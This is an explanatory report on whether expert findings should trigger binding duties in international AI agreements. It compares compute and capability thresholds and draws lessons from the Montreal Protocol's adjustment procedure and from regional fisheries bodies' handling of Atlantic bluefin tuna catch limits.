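# Letting scientific bodies trigger binding obligations in international AI agreements

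## What does it mean for a scientific body to trigger a treaty obligation?

An international AI agreement is a treaty in which states accept limits on how they, and the companies on their territory, develop artificial intelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the stricter proposals and found that most would impose heavy duties on systems above some threshold and few or none on systems below it. Someone then has to decide when a system has crossed the threshold and whether the threshold is still set correctly. This could be a technical body, a group of experts that the treaty charges with assessing evidence, or a political body, the meeting or council of governments that makes decisions under the treaty. An expert finding triggers an obligation if states have agreed beforehand that the finding will itself bring a legal duty into force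 or change one.

The usual argument for giving experts this role is speed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts American developers about seven months ahead of the nearest Chinese ones and notes that the fastest builder of a data centre for the most advanced models finished in around four months. Treaties usually take longer. According to Baker (2024) in *International law and advanced AI*, negotiators took more than ten years from the first United Nations discussions to agree the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Villalobos and Maas report in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that the Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention it builds on, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. They also mention one fast exception, the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which entered into force only four months after its parent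 convention.

### How a treaty binds and how it changes

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), states can consent in several ways. For major treaties, they usually do so by ratification, a formal act that follows signature and often needs a legislature's prior approval. According to Meyer (2014), in *Collective decision making in international governance*, the United States Senate withheld approval of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, despite broad support in both parties, partly for fear of ceding control over the content of obligations to international bodies. States that accept a scientific trigger cede some of that control.

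Amendments face the same obstacle. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. As the United Nations explains in its handbook on the final clauses of treaties, this creates two regimes under one treaty, one for the states that accepted the change and one for the rest. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) reports that, of the 20 substances added to the original list in the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, Australia had accepted none, India eight and China eleven. Such uneven acceptance may be tolerable for pesticides, but it could undo an AI agreement in which each party holds back because its rivals do.

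Drafters can avoid the patchwork by making each amendment bind all parties at once. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an amendment enters into force for every party once all the states that voted for it have ratified it, but a single negative vote blocks it. An analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website says one purpose of this arrangement is to avoid a "two-tiered" regime.

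A more common solution is to put principles and core duties in the treaty's main text and whatever will need frequent correction in an annex. The International Labour Organization (ILO) describes an annex as an integral and binding part of a treaty that normally contains its technical details. The annex can have its own, simpler amendment procedure. Under the ozone convention, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), a change to an annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected. Lawyers call this right to avoid a change by objecting in time an opt-out. Of the 491 amendment procedures that Bélanger and Morin found in environmental treaties, 163 apply only to annexes.

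States have been careful about what goes into annexes. The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* restricts its annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive scientific, technical, procedural or administrative material. Mexico, in comments on treaty-making that the United Nations published, wanted amendment without new ratification to remain an exception, allowed only for technical annexes.

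AI limits are hard to place on either side of that boundary. A cap on the computation used to train a model is a single number and would fit easily in an annex, yet lowering it tenfold could outlaw the next product of the largest companies in two countries. The survey by Bélanger and Morin gives some reason to expect resistance. Most of the procedures they examined let every party veto the adoption of an amendment. Treaties whose members are very unequal in economic weight are less likely to contain an amendment procedure. Bélanger and Morin read this as a sign that dominant states dislike commitments that others can change without their assent. Any serious AI agreement would include at least one dominant state, and probably two.

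### Five degrees of expert power

Experts can still have a strong role, because the default rules apply only where a treaty does not provide otherwise. States can consent once, at the start, to a procedure that will later bind them, though whether such consent makes the later duty legitimate is a separate question. The possible procedures can be ranked by how much power they give experts, from least to most.

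1. Governments may ignore the advice. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 had contributions from 33 countries and obliges none of them to act.
2. Governments decide, but only once advice exists. The annexes to a 2003 convention on seafarers' identity documents can change only on the advice of a special maritime body of the ILO, followed by a two-thirds vote.
3. Governments may accept or reject the advice but not rewrite it. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a commission of governments says yes or no when the World Health Organization recommends controls on a drug.
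4. The finding takes effect unless governments reject it. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, a technical change that the treaty's executive council recommends counts as approved if no party objects within 90 days.
5. A formula converts data into a duty. A harvest control rule in a fishery turns stock data into a catch limit by arithmetic that the parties settled beforehand.

From step four on, a finding leads to a duty even if governments deadlock, whereas up to step three deadlock leaves the law unchanged. A finding is therefore a trigger in the full sense only from step four. Lawyers and negotiators can still weaken that trigger. For example, under default adoption, a proposal takes effect unless enough states reject it in time, but this rule does little if a single state's rejection is enough to block the proposal.

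Under the test-ban treaty, for example, one objection sends a proposed change to the full conference of parties. The council that makes the recommendation consists of states, so the example illustrates the voting mechanism better than it illustrates deference to scientists. Under the timetable in the United Nations handbook, the council has 90 days to recommend, the parties have 90 more to object, and the change normally enters into force 180 days after its approval is announced. The process therefore takes about a year when nobody objects, which is longer than the American lead over China in Finke's estimate. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tried the procedure.

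Some designs fall between the steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits on training immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each holding a veto.

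### Three decisions inside one trigger

How much of this power states could sensibly give to experts depends on what the experts would be deciding. People discussing triggers often treat three separate decisions as one: how much risk is acceptable, how to measure it, and whether a particular case exceeds the acceptable level.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, shows the difference between a political bargain, a technical choice and a finding of fact. The treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Setting the cap at 150 rather than 50 was a bargain about security that physics could not settle. Choosing how to estimate an explosion's size was technical work, but it had political stakes because a test might comply under one method but not another. Judging whether a particular explosion exceeded the cap was a finding of fact.

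Finke gives an example of a treaty that leaves the three together. States ask an expert council to predict the likelihood of human extinction from unrestricted AI over the next 25 years, and tie the treaty's limits to the answer. Governments might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI systems differently from the council, and might as a group be more or less cautious than the experts. Finke expects states to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to join. One remedy is to ask narrower questions that specialists can largely agree on, such as whether someone has solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Finke recommends keeping the first decision with governments. A new organisation would propose the conditions for loosening the limits, and the parties would have to agree to them. Finke is writing about when to relax restrictions, but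 the reasoning applies equally to tightening them.

Technical judgments can never be fully separated from judgments about acceptable risk. For example, an expert who decides that a model "can" carry out an attack if it succeeds in one attempt out of ten, rather than nine out of ten, is choosing how much risk to accept, even though the choice appears to be about method.

### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

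There are two main candidates for the measuring decision in AI. The first is a capability threshold, a level of AI ability above which stricter duties apply. One of Finke's examples is a system that can carry out cyberattacks of a certain severity without human help. The idea already has some official standing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies setting out such thresholds and what they would do on reaching them, and that governments agreed to work towards a shared understanding of where the thresholds lie. A September 2026 call for an international body that reacts to capability thresholds goes further.

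A compute threshold is a limit on the number of elementary calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. It serves as a stand-in for capability, and a developer can estimate in advance how many operations training will take. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places general-purpose models in its "systemic risk" class when their training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

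Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Testing a finished model happens only after the potentially dangerous system exists. Compute is also easier to police because the specialised chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Finke describes the trade-off as one between accuracy (how well a condition tracks the real risk) and verifiability (how plainly everyone can see whether a party has met it).

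A compute threshold comes close to the fifth step of the scale, because the amount of computation used determines whether a duty applies. But better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed limit allows steadily stronger models. Scholefield and colleagues report a recommendation from the researchers Heim and Koessler to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. No ordinary amendment procedure could keep up with that, so even an automatic rule leaves open the question of who may change it. Experts also disagree widely on where to set the threshold initially. The treaty proposals in the same review set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread that probably reflects different tolerances for risk as much as different views of the technology.

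### Missed triggers and false triggers

Either kind of threshold can fail by imposing no duty when a dangerous system appears (a missed trigger) or by imposing one when the danger is absent (a false trigger).

Capability evaluations, which test what a system can do, are open to both errors. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless, since a model can answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice build a weapon. The claim that failing indicates safety seems too optimistic. Scholefield and colleagues also note that small changes in a test's wording can shift a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every capability that might matter.

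Righetti would therefore design tests whose results leave policymakers in little doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have also proposed a treaty, would instead require developers to show that a system is safe. Waiting for convincing proof of danger leads to more missed triggers but fewer false ones than requiring proof of safety. Test results can't settle which error is worse, because that judgment is part of deciding how much risk is acceptable.

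If governments must act before a duty arises, a deadlocked council will miss triggers, whereas if the duty arises by default, deadlock will leave false triggers in place. The thirty-day rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to allow a fast alarm while limiting the harm from a mistaken one to a month, but a single council member could also make a genuine alarm lapse. Errors will not be random, either. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition that would free them from restrictions, regardless of its purpose, and warns that others may spend resources on keeping restrictions that are no longer necessary.

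### Four regimes to compare

The best evidence on how triggers work in practice comes from four groups of older treaties: the ozone agreements, the regional fisheries bodies, the international lists of controlled drugs and dangerous chemicals, and the World Health Organization's system for declaring health emergencies. In each, governments agreed in advance how expert findings could lead to state action, on a subject whose details they knew would change. The findings also cost somebody money, whether a chemical manufacturer, a fishing fleet or a country that loses trade and visitors during an outbreak, so some parties always have a reason to dispute the science or influence the scientists.

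These cases resemble AI in different ways. New drugs and chemicals keep appearing, as new models do, and each needs its own assessment. Fisheries scientists work with uncertain estimates of stocks that change every year, while the states that would have to limit their catch compete with one another. Health emergencies require decisions within days, based on partial information. Ozone depletion is the least like AI in pace. Finke contrasts its slow, roughly linear course with the fast, exponential development of AI. The ozone convention could begin with research and no binding cuts, but Finke concludes that an AI agreement should have its restrictions in place from the first day and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be settled later.

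## How did the ozone treaty turn scientific assessments into tighter limits?

The ozone convention of 1985 committed its members to research but left them free to keep making the chemicals suspected of damaging the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. The drafters expected the science to change, so they gave governments, but not scientists, the power to tighten the limits quickly. The Protocol is at step two of the five-step scale, where governments decide but only once advice exists. Under an unusual procedure called adjustment, once governments agree on a tighter limit for a chemical already on the list, that limit binds every party without new ratification.

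### From assessment to duty

The treaty limits each party's consumption of each group of chemicals to a percentage of what it consumed in a base year, which for the original CFCs was 1986. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. To calculate it, officials multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much ozone a tonne destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and add up the results for each group. A hundred tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and fifty tonnes of CFC-115 (potential 0.6) therefore count as 130.

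Articles 2 and 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set out how governments change such a limit:

1. At least every four years, governments review the controls, using reports from expert panels that they have convened beforehand.
2. The secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
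3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus at the meeting.
4. If that fails, they can vote as a last resort. Adoption takes two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The United Nations, as keeper of the treaty, notifies the parties. Six months later the new limit takes effect, unless the decision sets another date.

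A party that voted against the adjustment is still bound by it unless it leaves the Protocol, which requires a year's notice. The drafters could have allowed opt-outs, as they did for the list of products that parties must not import from non-members. Domestic courts may not enforce the parties' later decisions. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an American appeals court declined to treat one such decision, on exemptions for a pesticide, as law.

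Because of the two six-month periods, even an uncontested adjustment takes about a year to become binding after it is proposed. The scientific review that precedes the proposal takes even longer.

### The double majority

The original 1987 voting rule required the agreement of two-thirds of the parties, who also had to represent at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A group of states that used more than half could therefore block any change, and the United States and the European Community together used roughly that share in the mid-1980s. Developing countries used little, so they had almost no weight under this test, although future growth in their use could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. China and India had not joined the treaty.

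At their second meeting, in London in 1990, the parties removed the consumption test. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) contains its replacement, the double majority in step four. If about 150 developing parties and 50 others all vote, a proposal needs 134 votes. The developing countries could supply all of these, but the proposal would still fail unless 26 of the other 50 agreed. Likewise, the richer states cannot impose a cut on the poorer ones. No single state has a veto, however much it produces. States were giving up the right to ratify each new limit, and a collective veto was probably the least they would accept in return.

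The parties have never used the vote. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the secretariat hoped a dispute over committee seats would not have to go to a vote, which would be the first under the Protocol. The parties settled the dispute by acclamation. All the adjustments adopted at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 therefore passed by consensus.

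The majority rule may work without being used, because states that expect to lose a vote give way before anyone calls one. Or governments may propose only what nobody will block, in which case the Protocol runs on consensus and the majority rule has no effect. Recent meetings fit the second explanation better. When parties disagreed in November 2026 about new monitoring stations and about illegal trade, they postponed both decisions instead of voting. Neither decision was an adjustment, though, and governments may be more willing to outvote each other over a limit than over an administrative arrangement.

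### Adjustments and amendments

Adjustments work only for chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which must wait for ratifications and binds only the states that ratify it. Later adjustments to that chemical's limits also bind only the states that accepted controls on it.

The London meeting used both routes at once, which allows a fair comparison of their speed. Its adjustments to the original CFC limits took effect in March 1991, about eight months after adoption. Its amendment, which added ten more CFCs and two solvents, entered into force in August 1992, more than two years after adoption.

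The Kigali Amendment shows the same gap on a larger scale. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted as replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because they were not on any list, governments had to follow the parent convention's amendment procedure, according to the decision reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). States first proposed controls in 2009 and adopted the amendment in October 2016. It entered into force in January 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022. By July 2026, 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, whereas 197 had ratified every earlier amendment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The controls came into force for Azerbaijan only in 2026, and its delegates were still asking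 that summer how to set a baseline.

States have to ratify an amendment only once to add a chemical. Now that HFCs are listed, the parties can tighten the HFC timetable by adjustment, without another ratification. If an AI treaty worked the same way and listed training computation, governments could lower that limit quickly, but they would have to ratify an amendment to cover a danger from another source, such as new ways of running existing models.

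### How a question reaches governments

Three panels supply the advice. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects health, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel assesses substitutes and costs to judge how fast industry could do without a chemical. It relies on more than 150 volunteers, some from the industries concerned.

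The science panel's assessment is much like a very large review article. For the 2026 assessment, according to the timetable from NOAA, the American oceanic and atmospheric agency, authors finished their second drafts in January, outside reviewers read them in April, and journals had to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June. Scientists spent a week in Geneva in July settling the executive summary. Government delegates do not negotiate its wording. The full report is due on 31 December 2026, and governments will take up the panels' findings in 2027. If they adopted an adjustment that November, it would bind parties from about the middle of 2028. That is two years after the cut-off for evidence, a tolerable delay for a gas that stays in the atmosphere for half a century.

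Between these assessments, governments put questions to the panels by formal decision. The panels answer at a working-group meeting in the summer, delegates question them in public, and smaller groups draft a text. The full meeting of the parties decides in the autumn whether to adopt it. This process can be quick. In 2026 Canada submitted information about a new way of destroying unwanted chemicals with a steam plasma arc. The technology panel's specialists judged it a distinct technology that parties might wish to approve, the working group forwarded a draft decision in July, and the parties approved it in November.

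Scientific findings can also lead to repeated requests for analysis instead of tighter limits. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that escapes from factories making another refrigerant, and atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions than countries report. Governments asked about the gap in 2023, and UNEP documents list answers from both the science and technology panels. The parties asked for more analysis in 2024 and again in 2025. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked the science panel for further work, but they had still not imposed a new duty on any party.

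Governments also have a good deal of control over what the panels study. In July 2026 Lesotho wanted an assessment of nitrous oxide, which it described as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol. It presented the proposal briefly and then withdrew it, explaining that the African states needed to consult further among themselves. Although Lesotho had asked only for information, Bahrain, with support from Saudi Arabia and others, argued that new commitments could put existing work at risk, that farming depends on the gas and that other treaties would suit the subject better. The science panel is not entirely dependent on such requests, since its co-chairs can bring emerging issues to the parties themselves, as WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* explains. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a co-sponsor of the scientific assessments.)

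Experts have the least influence over money. In May 2026 the technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion to meet their obligations in 2027–2029. Donor governments questioned the panel's assumptions, and the panel conceded that it was optimistic to assume that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would join. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, little more than half the low end of the panel's original estimate.

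### How a halving of CFCs became a phase-out

The CFC timetable is the best example of the procedure working as intended. The table shows the limits for developed countries at each stage. The last column shows the total consumption allowed from 1995 to 2000 for a country that consumed 100 tonnes in 1986, excluding special allowances.

| Decision | Cuts from the 1986 level | Permitted total, 1995–2000 |
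| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 405 tonnes |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | 145 tonnes |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 | 25 tonnes |

Negotiators agreed on the halving before anyone had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had reported in 1985. The second cut, from 80% to 50%, was to happen unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so deadlock would have left the cut in place. This rule was closer to a real trigger than anything in the adjustment procedure, although it carried out a bargain governments had already struck and did not respond to a new finding. Later events superseded it before it was tested.

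Research flights into the ozone hole in August and September 1987 showed that ozone was disappearing where reactive chlorine was abundant, which tied the loss to CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Less than two weeks later DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

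The first assessments under Article 6 followed in 1989. The scientists found that chlorine in the upper atmosphere had reached about three parts per billion, up from about two when the ozone hole first appeared, and that it would keep rising even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. To bring it back down, countries would have to give up CFCs altogether and control two solvents that the Protocol did not cover. The technology panel judged that industry could eliminate nearly all use of the original CFCs by 2000. The London decisions closely matched these findings. An adjustment required countries to phase out the listed CFCs by 2000, and the amendment added the two solvents to the Protocol.

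The next round of assessments, in 1991, added evidence of ozone loss over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people spend more time outdoors and crops are growing. In early 1992 NASA measured record levels of reactive chlorine over the far north, and within days President George H. W. Bush promised to end American production by the end of 1995. In November the parties met in Copenhagen and brought the phase-out forward by four years, to 1996.

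Developing countries had a ten-year delay, and their own phase-out ended in 2010.

Each time governments tightened the limits, they had both new evidence of harm and news that industry could cope, and it is hard to say which mattered more. If the science panel had reported the same ozone losses but the technology panel had reported no substitutes, governments could lawfully have left the limits unchanged.

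### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. They attributed this to a rise in global emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, roughly a quarter, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 illegally.

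The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in the summer of 2018 that foam manufacturers in China had admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then the parties had asked the science and technology panels to explain the rise, and Chinese authorities were inspecting factories and closing illegal plants. Papers published in 2021 showed that emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level by 2019.

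Because the limit was already zero, governments needed evidence of a violation rather than an adjustment. That evidence came from air samples that scientists were collecting for other purposes. They reported the rise six years after it began. Nobody could confidently locate the rest of the emissions, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station nearby.

This weakness remains eight years later. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties acknowledged the gaps in the monitoring network but could not agree on arrangements for countries that would host new stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. Because the treaty's limits are already zero, losing that ability may threaten it more than any defect in its voting rules.

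### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone layer is slowly recovering. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026, after the executive summary.

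The Protocol's definition of production excludes chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that this exclusion assumed that only 0.5 per cent of feedstock would escape into the air and that feedstock production would decline. They found that neither assumption held. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The procedure depends on experts reporting when an assumption fails, and they have done so. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment had already found larger feedstock emissions than expected. Governments discussed the subject in 2025 but postponed a decision.

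The last two years also show why a treaty should not tie a legal duty to a single season's reading. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was among the smallest in decades. According to WMO (2026), its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat reports that scientists attribute this mainly to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica and still consider the recovery on track. A rule that tightened limits whenever the hole exceeded a certain size would have done so in 2026 but not in 2025, even though the underlying problem was slightly less severe in 2026.

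### Which explanations of success hold up?

The Montreal Protocol had five conditions in its favor. A few companies made CFCs, substitutes were on the way, rich states paid poorer ones to switch, countries outside the treaty lost access to trade, and regulators could count the tonnes. Critics of using the Protocol as a model usually cite these conditions to argue that ozone was an easy case. But the conditions did not matter equally, and the Protocol's record with other chemicals helps show how much each one mattered.

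The small number of producers clearly helped at the start. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its change of mind altered the politics. Having few producers matters less for keeping the limits in place, since the foam makers of 2018 found suppliers long after the big companies had left the business.

A chemical's use seems unlikely to end completely without substitutes, but having them does not guarantee that it will. Aircraft engines and cargo holds still depend on halon 1301 for fire suppression. Planes now in production will need it for at least fifty years, although the treaty's specialists expect supplies to run out around 2035. Developed countries nevertheless stopped producing halons in 1994 because recycled stocks could cover the remaining uses. The fumigant methyl bromide has good alternatives for many of its uses in treating traded goods, but those uses continue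 because the Protocol exempts them. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped declining.

Funding was part of the bargain that brought in the large developing countries, including China in 1991 and India in 1992. The London Amendment created a fund to cover their extra costs, and under the amendment their ability to comply depends on receiving that help. If inadequate support leaves a developing country unable to comply, it can notify the secretariat. This suspends action against the country until the parties have considered the matter.

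Trade limits made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Parties had to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Under a rule added in London, a state counts as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so refusing to ratify an amendment puts its trade in the chemicals it covers at risk. This probably explains much of the near-universal ratification of the older amendments. The equivalent ban for HFCs starts only in 2033, which may be one reason 25 parties have been slow to ratify.

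All the rest depends on being able to measure compliance. A limit in tonnes leaves little to argue about, and countries' reported figures can be checked against atmospheric measurements, which no government controls. But the check doesn't always settle who is responsible. In the HFC-23 dispute, the measurements disagreed with the reported figures, and nobody could say whose factories were the cause.

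The adjustment procedure shortened the time between agreement and duty, and made the duty the same for every party. It did not create the conditions described above or make governments agree, since the parties could have refused every proposal. At Copenhagen, for example, the parties agreed that the 75% cut had to start on 1 January 1994. Because the cut was an adjustment, it took effect in September 1993. The amendment adopted at the same meeting entered into force only in June 1994, so a cut that depended on it would have missed its starting date and would then have bound only the states that had ratified.

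Some of the reduction would have happened anyway, because the United States had already promised to stop and European governments had similar plans. Those promises did not bind competitors in other countries, but the adjustment turned them into a duty for every developed country in the Protocol, including those that had promised nothing.

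## Why do fisheries bodies overrule their scientists, and what do pre-agreed catch rules change?

Industry was learning to replace the chemicals that ozone negotiators were limiting, but fishing fleets have no substitute for fish. A state that cuts its own catch may only leave more for its rivals. Regional fisheries bodies exist to handle this problem for stocks that cross borders or live on the high seas. In most of them, a committee of scientists estimates the stock's size and advises how much fleets can safely take. Governments then agree on a total allowable catch, the most that all fleets together may take in a year, and divide it into national quotas. A state that dislikes the decision can usually opt out.

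Members of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) have six months to object to a decision, with short extensions if any member objects. The decision then binds every member that has not objected. If a majority objects, it binds no one. ICCAT's convention allows votes, but members almost always set catch limits by consensus. Governments can therefore weaken the effect of scientific advice when they bargain over the limit, and again afterwards by opting out or letting their fleets exceed it.

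### How governments doubled the advice on bluefin tuna

Atlantic bluefin is a large, long-lived tuna that sells for high prices in Japan. ICCAT manages it as two stocks, a big one in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean and a much smaller one in the west. Overfishing in the east was an old problem. A history published by CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, describes a 1990s plan to cut eastern catches by a quarter by the end of 1998.

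By 2006 ICCAT's scientists were warning that the eastern stock might soon collapse. Catches were increasingly uncertain, particularly in the Mediterranean, so the scientists sought separate estimates of how much the fleets could catch, according to ICCAT's *Report of the 2006 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2007). Their advice pointed to a limit of about 15,000 tonnes. The United States supported that figure, but the European Commission proposed a much higher one, and ICCAT adopted the higher one. Its recovery plan (ICCAT 2006) allowed 29,500 tonnes in 2007, falling to 25,500 tonnes in 2010. The plan's preamble repeats the scientists' warning of collapse and their call for substantial reductions in catch. The Canadian government complained in *Annual Meeting of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* that the outcome fell short of its expectations.

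Members did not keep to even this limit. When they met in Tokyo in January 2007 to divide it, Libya and Turkey set their own quotas outside the agreed total and Libya objected to the plan, according to a release by the campaign group WWF that Pick-upau reposted as *The future looks bleak for Mediterranean* (2007). The European Community then declared a catch of about 21,220 tonnes, well above its share, and ICCAT (2007) ordered it to give up nearly 1,500 tonnes a year from later quotas to make up for the excess. In a separate resolution, ICCAT (2007) acknowledged that members had not fully carried out the plan in its first season.

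The catch table in ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)* puts the eastern catch for 2007 at about 61,000 tonnes, twice the limit and four times what scientists had advised. About 28,000 tonnes of this is an allowance scientists added for catches they believed went unreported. The table has no such allowance from 2008 onwards, so part of the apparent drop to about 24,500 tonnes in 2008 may reflect a change in counting.

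In 2008 ICCAT published an independent review it had commissioned from Glenn Hurry, Moritaka Hayashi and Jean-Jacques Maguire. They wrote that its management of eastern bluefin was widely regarded as "an international disgrace" and recommended suspending the fishery until members obeyed the rules. They mostly blamed the members' conduct, not the organisation's design. At Marrakech that November, governments set a limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, still well above what scientists had advised. The Independent blamed politicians with powerful fishing groups in their constituencies.

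ICCAT made the large cut a year later, in November 2009, when it lowered the 2010 limit to 13,500 tonnes. At the time, CITES had before it a proposal from Monaco to ban international trade in the fish, which would have closed the Japanese market to exporters. CITES members rejected the ban in March 2010, but ICCAT lowered the limit again, to 12,900 tonnes for 2011, and the eastern catch that year was under 10,000 tonnes. The scientific warning had hardly changed since 2006, but by ignoring it fleets now risked losing their best customers.

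The stock recovered faster than most people expected, helped by the cuts, tighter controls on vessels and landings, and probably some good spawning years. Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar assessed the organisation again in *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review* (2016). They found better management, particularly of eastern bluefin, but were newly worried about bigeye tuna, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016). By 2024 the eastern limit had risen to 40,570 tonnes, and fleets caught about 39,400.

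### How often do limits exceed the advice?

Fisheries bodies often set catch limits above scientific advice, and bluefin was an extreme case. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter et al., 2016) compared the limits that European Union ministers set for north-east Atlantic stocks between 2001 and 2015 with the scientific advice. About seven in ten limits exceeded the advice, and the average excess was around 20 per cent, although the gap narrowed over the period. The comparison is imperfect because quotas and advice do not always cover the same areas, and it does not measure how much the fleets caught or whether stocks shrank.

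EU ministers decide by qualified majority and cannot opt out afterwards, so the European result shows that consensus and objection rights cannot fully explain why fisheries bodies overrule their scientists. A minister who wins a bigger quota gets the credit at once, while the harm from a smaller stock comes later and affects every fleet.

Vague advice makes it easier to give in to this temptation. Grantly Galland and colleagues (2018), who worked for conservation groups, reviewed ICCAT's decisions and found that governments followed the scientists more often when the advice was clear. ICCAT (2022) acknowledged a similar problem in the preamble to its bluefin procedure, recalling that it had often had difficulty setting limits from scientific advice and that poor data had made it hard for the scientists to give robust advice.

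### How a harvest control rule works

The procedure was meant to end the yearly argument. Its core is a harvest control rule, the kind of formula that ranks highest on the five-step scale of expert power. ICCAT calls the whole arrangement a management procedure because it also specifies which data go into the formula, how often scientists run it and when governments may disregard the result. The bluefin version works as follows.

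1. Governments choose the objectives. For bluefin they wanted at least a 60% probability that each stock would be neither depleted nor overfished, and no more than a 15% chance that it would fall below a danger level. That level is 40% of the breeding stock that supports the largest sustainable catch. They also wanted high catches and no sudden changes.
2. Scientists test candidate formulas on simulated fish. They built 48 computer models of the two stocks, each with different assumptions, and ran every candidate 48 times in each model over 30 years, or 2,304 runs in all.
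3. Governments pick one of the candidates after seeing how each one trades catch against safety.
4. Every three years, scientists put new measurements into the chosen formula and report the result.
5. Governments adopt that result as the limit, unless the scientists find exceptional circumstances, meaning that something has happened that the simulations did not allow for. The scientists check for this every year.

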